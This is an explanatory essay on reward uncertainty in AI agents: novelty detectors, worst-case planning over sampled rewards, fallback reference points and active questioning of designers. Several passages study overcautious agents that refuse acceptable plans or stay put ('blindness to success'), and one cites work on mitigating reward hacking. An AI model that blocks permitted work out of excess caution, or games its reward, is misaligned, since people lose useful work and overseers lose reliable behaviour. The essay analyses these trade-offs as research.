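*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for two existing methods. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, and the novel ones from four other collections. DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images paired with text:

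| Method | Novel images accepted, average | Range over the four collections | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, comparing each image with its nearest training images | 28% | 6–43% | 92% |
| CLIP, comparing each image with the names of known categories | 43% | 31–58% | 91% |

Even the better method accepted more than a quarter of the novel images, though the AUC figures look reassuring. These methods are baselines that the paper's own method is meant to improve on, so they don't represent the best that detectors can do.

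Suppose Rob used a detector as good as the DINOv2 one and crossed 10,000 cells, ten of which were unfamiliar to the detector. It would flag about seven of the ten, along with about 500 familiar cells. Seeing the same lava patch from several angles might help, but a detector that misses lava from one angle will often miss it from another.

More recent papers report improvement. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests two methods that use a foundation model's features without further training, and reports that both improve with larger models. Its tests include "near" novelty, where the new images resemble the familiar ones and are harder to detect. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multi-round conversation with a multimodal language model, which handles images and text, and reports consistent gains over two earlier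 methods on near novelty.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) finds that the intermediate layers of a vision model contain signs of novelty that complement those in the final layer, and that combining the layers improves detection. This could help with hazards that disappear when software turns readings into features. If Rob's reward depends only on the final labels, a detector that also uses the intermediate layers might flag lava labeled as dirt.

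### What would show that dangerous novelty leaves a trace

These evaluations measure whether a detector can recognise new categories or new collections of images, most of which are harmless, but not how often it would notice a forgotten hazard. A blocked flue is dangerous even though the heater looks the same as always, while a new sofa may look unfamiliar and pose no danger. A detector could therefore score well on every benchmark above and still miss most accidents.

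Better evidence would come from accidents and near misses that an agent's designers had not anticipated. Researchers would recover the sensor readings leading up to each incident. They would train a detector only on data from before the incident and set its threshold in advance, at a false alarm rate that users could tolerate. They would then measure the share of incidents that the detector flagged while the agent could still have stopped.

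Even a small study could be informative. If the detector flagged 15 of 20 independent incidents, this would be fairly strong evidence that it catches more than half, since a detector that caught exactly half would flag 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% would require 59 incidents without a miss.

Running detectors at several stages would also show where the trace disappears. If a detector flagged an incident from the raw readings but not from the features used for the reward, the agent could monitor its readings directly. If the detector found nothing in the raw readings, the agent would need another sensor or a person's help. The researchers would have to choose incidents by the harm done, regardless of what the sensors recorded. Otherwise they might leave out cases such as the blocked flue because the log for that day looked normal,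 and so overstate how often danger leaves a trace.

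## What caution costs and what the agent falls back on

A detector can identify unfamiliar ground ahead, but not what Rob should do instead. The option that worst-case planning picks may waste time, miss something valuable or be dangerous itself. The choice depends largely on where the planner takes the minimum and what it compares the rewards with, two details that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in an appendix.

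### One minimum or many

Write φ(s) for the features of a single state s, and s₁, s₂, … for the states along a trajectory ξ. The rule introduced earlier takes one minimum over the sampled weights w for the whole trajectory:

score of ξ = min over w of [w·φ(s₁) + w·φ(s₂) + …]

The alternative takes a separate minimum for each state:

score of ξ = [min over w of w·φ(s₁)] + [min over w of w·φ(s₂)] + …

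The second score is never higher than the first, because it can use a different reward for each state. It is also easier to compute, because Rob can work out the worst value of each cell once and then use an ordinary planner. The first score takes a single minimum for the whole trajectory, which can't be split into values for each cell, so it needs another technique, such as linear programming.

An example shows why the state-by-state rule may have worked better with sampled rewards in Lavaland. Suppose a route crosses four unfamiliar terrains whose weights have independent standard normal priors, and Rob draws 100 samples. Each terrain's weight will almost certainly be below −1 in at least one sample. But all four weights are below −1 in only about one sample in 1,600, so Rob has about a 6% chance of drawing such a sample.

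The stricter rule can also refuse plans for no good reason. Suppose Rob has two candidate rewards, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a plan that visits each feature once:

| Reward weights | First state | Second state | Whole plan | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If Rob takes one minimum over the whole trajectory, it scores the plan at +1 and carries it out. If it takes a separate minimum for each state, the score falls to −2 and Rob stays put, because it is then planning as though the weights were (−1, −1), which match neither candidate.

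The state-by-state rule can therefore block a plan that is acceptable under every candidate. This may prevent an accident if all the candidates fail to account for a danger, but if the plan is good, Rob loses a point unnecessarily. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it depends on whether the candidates differ on parts of the plan, and those differences may be unrelated to the danger. It also can't help if lava has the same features as dirt.

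### Why the candidates need a common zero

As with the colour-coded terrain, Rob's evidence can't distinguish rewards that differ only by an added constant. This doesn't affect a planner that averages the candidate rewards, because a constant changes the value of every option equally. But the constants can change which option a worst-case planner chooses.

In the invented route example, let candidate A give lava a weight of 0 and candidate B a weight of −2.5. Adding 5 to both of B's scores doesn't change which route B favours, or by how much:

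| | Direct route through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Candidate B | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Worst case | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Candidate B with 5 added | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| Worst case after the addition | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Rob takes the detour before the addition and drives into the lava after it. Candidate B still ranks the lava route lower than the detour, but its scores are now too high to ever be the minimum.

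Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that it took him a long time to work out why. A common way to sample from a posterior is to move randomly among the possible rewards, spending more time on the likelier ones. The data didn't constrain the constants, so they drifted at random and determined the minimum more often than the rewards' actual content did.

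The solution is to give all the candidates a common reference point and score each plan by its advantage over it:

score of ξ = min over w of [w·φ(ξ) − w·φ(reference)]

A constant now appears in both terms and cancels. But the reference point always scores 0. If Rob can carry it out, Rob will choose another plan only if that plan beats the reference point under every sampled reward. The reference point is therefore also Rob's fallback when the sampled rewards disagree. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if you want a system to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case".

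### Three reference points and a railway crossing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The simplest is the initial state, which makes Rob try to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another is the average of the features that the proxy reward produced in training, which makes Rob look for a route resembling its training behaviour.

The third compares a plan with all the other trajectories available. For each candidate reward, the planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories from the plan's reward. The result is the log probability that a person who mostly chooses well by that reward would choose that plan. Rob then picks a plan that is not very unlikely under any candidate. This roughly controls for how much reward is available in the environment.

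The training features did best, though the results are shown only in a bar chart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this advantage to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let Rob find a route much like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice of fallback to depend on the situation.

In an invented case, someone switches Rob on while it is standing on a railway crossing. Rob can stay on the rails or move onto the gravel beside them, and both surfaces are new to it. Compared with familiar dirt, candidate A values the rails at −5 and the gravel at 0, while candidate B values the rails at 0 and the gravel at −1. A train is coming, so candidate A's values are correct.

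| Reference point | Worst score for staying | Worst score for moving | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0 | −1 | Stays on the rails |
| Training features (dirt) | −5 | −1 | Moves |
| Other trajectories | −5.0 | −1.3 | Moves |

When Rob uses the initial state as its reference point, it stays because moving would be slightly worse under B. Staying would lose much more under A, but that loss doesn't count against staying because staying scores 0 under every candidate. Rob therefore can't tell from the scores that its fallback is dangerous.

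Copying the training behaviour can be just as harmful. In the earlier example of the gas heater with a blocked flue, Rob lit the heater in training, so lighting it would be the natural fallback. Alice needs less foresight to choose one safe fallback than to list every hazard, but she still has to know that it will be safe in places she hasn't seen.

### A whole policy as the fallback

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a reference policy instead of a reference state. Every candidate reward must have the same average and the same spread over the situations that this policy encounters. The researchers prove that, if the true reward is among the candidates, the agent's gain over the reference policy is at least

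r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, P is the agent's improvement on the proxy in standard deviations, and D measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. If the agent copies the reference policy, P and D are both zero, and so is the lower bound on its gain. For another policy with a P of 1 and a D of 2, the bound is +0.46 if r is 0.9, but −0.52 if r is 0.4. When r is 0.4, a cautious agent would copy the reference policy instead.

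The bound doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes. Candidate rewards for those actions can be arbitrarily low, so in theory the agent avoids them however promising they look.

In simulations of traffic control and a pandemic, the researchers sampled 1,000 rewards at each of several correlation levels and compared the average performance of five policies. The reference policy did worst at every level, which suggests that an agent that fell back on it whenever r seemed low would have given up a lot of reward. The researchers also say there is currently no principled way to choose the best r.

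Allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of known features reduced the agent's excessive caution. It also gave the best worst-case results when the true reward used those features. That advantage shrank when the evaluation included features absent from training, while the unrestricted version's results barely declined.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids potentially good things as well as bad ones, such as "a giant pot of gold". Suppose an unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be worth +10 or −1. Its average value is 4.5, but a worst-case planner scores it at −1 and goes around it, so the robot never learns what the terrain is worth.

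In the small gridworld of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the cautious agent gave up 2.8 points of expected value to go round an unknown tile. Whether such a loss is reasonable depends on how often unfamiliar things are dangerous. In the route example, Rob gives up 0.4 for each detour. If dangerous terrain carries a penalty of 100, avoiding all unfamiliar terrain is worthwhile on average only when more than one in 250 unfamiliar terrains is dangerous. The worst-case rule doesn't account for this frequency, so Rob takes the detour whenever at least one sampled reward penalises the terrain enough.

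*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a theoretical case for accepting the drawbacks of caution. It studies an agent that learns a reward from people's comparisons of actions. It proves that an agent which maximises the best-fitting reward can, in some problems, earn at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic agent, which discounts actions that are rare in the data, does better. The bound on its loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

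This result assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the comparisons cover the best policy's choices well enough. An unfamiliar pot of gold violates the second condition because it appears in none of the comparisons. The theorem therefore supports caution when good options are well represented in the data, but it doesn't show that the agent loses little by avoiding everything new.

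Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior better. Two later methods implement this.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

A proxy reward shows which behaviour Alice considers best on her test site, but gives little information about how she ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with an agent that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts her reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that the reward doesn't penalise night flights. Later, the agent books a night flight because it is cheaper.

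In this method, she picks which of a small set of reward functions leads to the best behaviour. Here, one reward function would lead the agent to pick an $8 daytime flight, and the other would lead it to pick a $6 night flight. She wouldn't choose either if the $7 flight were available, but her preference for the $8 flight shows how she feels about flying at night.

Such questions can convey far more than a single choice. If Alice never makes mistakes, choosing the best of ten rewards has 10 possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 3,628,800 orderings. The agent selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

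information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward

The second term discourages questions that she would answer almost at random. The agent can also ask her to set the weights of one or a few features while it holds the others fixed.

The researchers tested the method on flight shopping and on a 10 by 10 gridworld of hot and cold objects, each with 20 features. They simulated Alice's answers, asked 20 questions per experiment and measured performance in 100 new environments. Small questions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and selected questions did much better than random ones.

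An agent can also become sure of a wrong answer. In one test, the true reward included interactions between features, but one version of the agent considered only weighted sums of features. After its questions, it had little uncertainty left and still performed badly in new environments. A version that allowed interactions learned the reward well, even though it asked only about weighted sums.

These tests don't measure what an agent loses by being cautious, because the agent planned with the average reward. The paper also acknowledges that the method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, as with lava in inverse reward design.

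### Questions about places the robot has been

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* addresses this by having the robot ask a person about environments it encounters during deployment. The robot stores these environments until it has a batch, then selects one question for the whole batch. The person answers it separately for each environment, since a reward that leads to good behaviour in one may lead to bad behaviour in another. The robot carries what it learns into the next batch and plans cautiously in the meantime.

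The author ran this in simulation, with a program giving the answers:

| Batches | Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed to find the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

With the same type of question in a single environment, the earlier method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. Varying the environment seems to have helped more than asking more questions about the same one.

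In another experiment, each new batch included features that had been zero in all earlier environments. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. This test is the closest of these to the lava problem, but every candidate reward had a weight for the new features from the start, so the robot had to learn the value of something it could already detect. Nobody could answer a question about a new feature until the robot had encountered it, so the robot had only caution to rely on in the first encounter. Early on, the cautious planner's routes had about half as much variance in reward as those of a planner that used the average.

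While the robot was unsure of the reward, its safe routes earned much less than the best ones. The loss fell sharply only when the robot had almost identified the reward. By about then it no longer needed to be cautious, because the average planner also performed as well as possible.

The paper compares two kinds of cautious planner. One scored each state by the lowest of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The other used the average of the sampled rewards minus their variance, with the variance multiplied by a coefficient of 1 or 100. A coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty. On one map, the agent stayed close to its starting point when the planner used either the lowest of 100 samples or a coefficient of 100. The paper calls this "blindness to success", because the agent values certainty so highly that it may ignore its goal.

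A very large coefficient can even make an agent choose harm. Suppose a useful action has an average reward of 2 and a variance of 1, while every candidate agrees that a harmful action is worth −5:

| Coefficient | Score of the useful action | Score of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −5 |
| 100 | −98 | −5 |

With the larger coefficient, the agent prefers the harmful action because the agent is certain how bad that action is. Scoring each action by its lowest sample would avoid this mistake as long as the useful action scored at least −5 in every sample.

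### Choosing questions by what is at stake

Searches found no direct successor to the batch method from 2025 or 2026, but related work continues on which questions to ask and how to plan with the answers. Choosing questions by information gain gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward, including uncertainty that would never affect a decision. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an older alternative, which is to ask an expert what to do in states where the agent's own action might be much worse than the expert's. This method still produces no questions when every candidate reward function rates the harmful action as acceptable.

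*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines selected questions with worst-case planning. The agent considers all the reward weights reasonably consistent with people's answers and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. More answers shrink the set, so the agent has less reason to avoid options that people have told it about.

The number of questions can still be large. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports how many queries a simulated human–robot system needed before its reward model predicted preferences with a 10% error rate. Random selection took 958 queries, selection for information gain took 563, and a method that concentrated on close decisions took 413. It also reports that accuracy levelled off when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, however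 well the queries were chosen.
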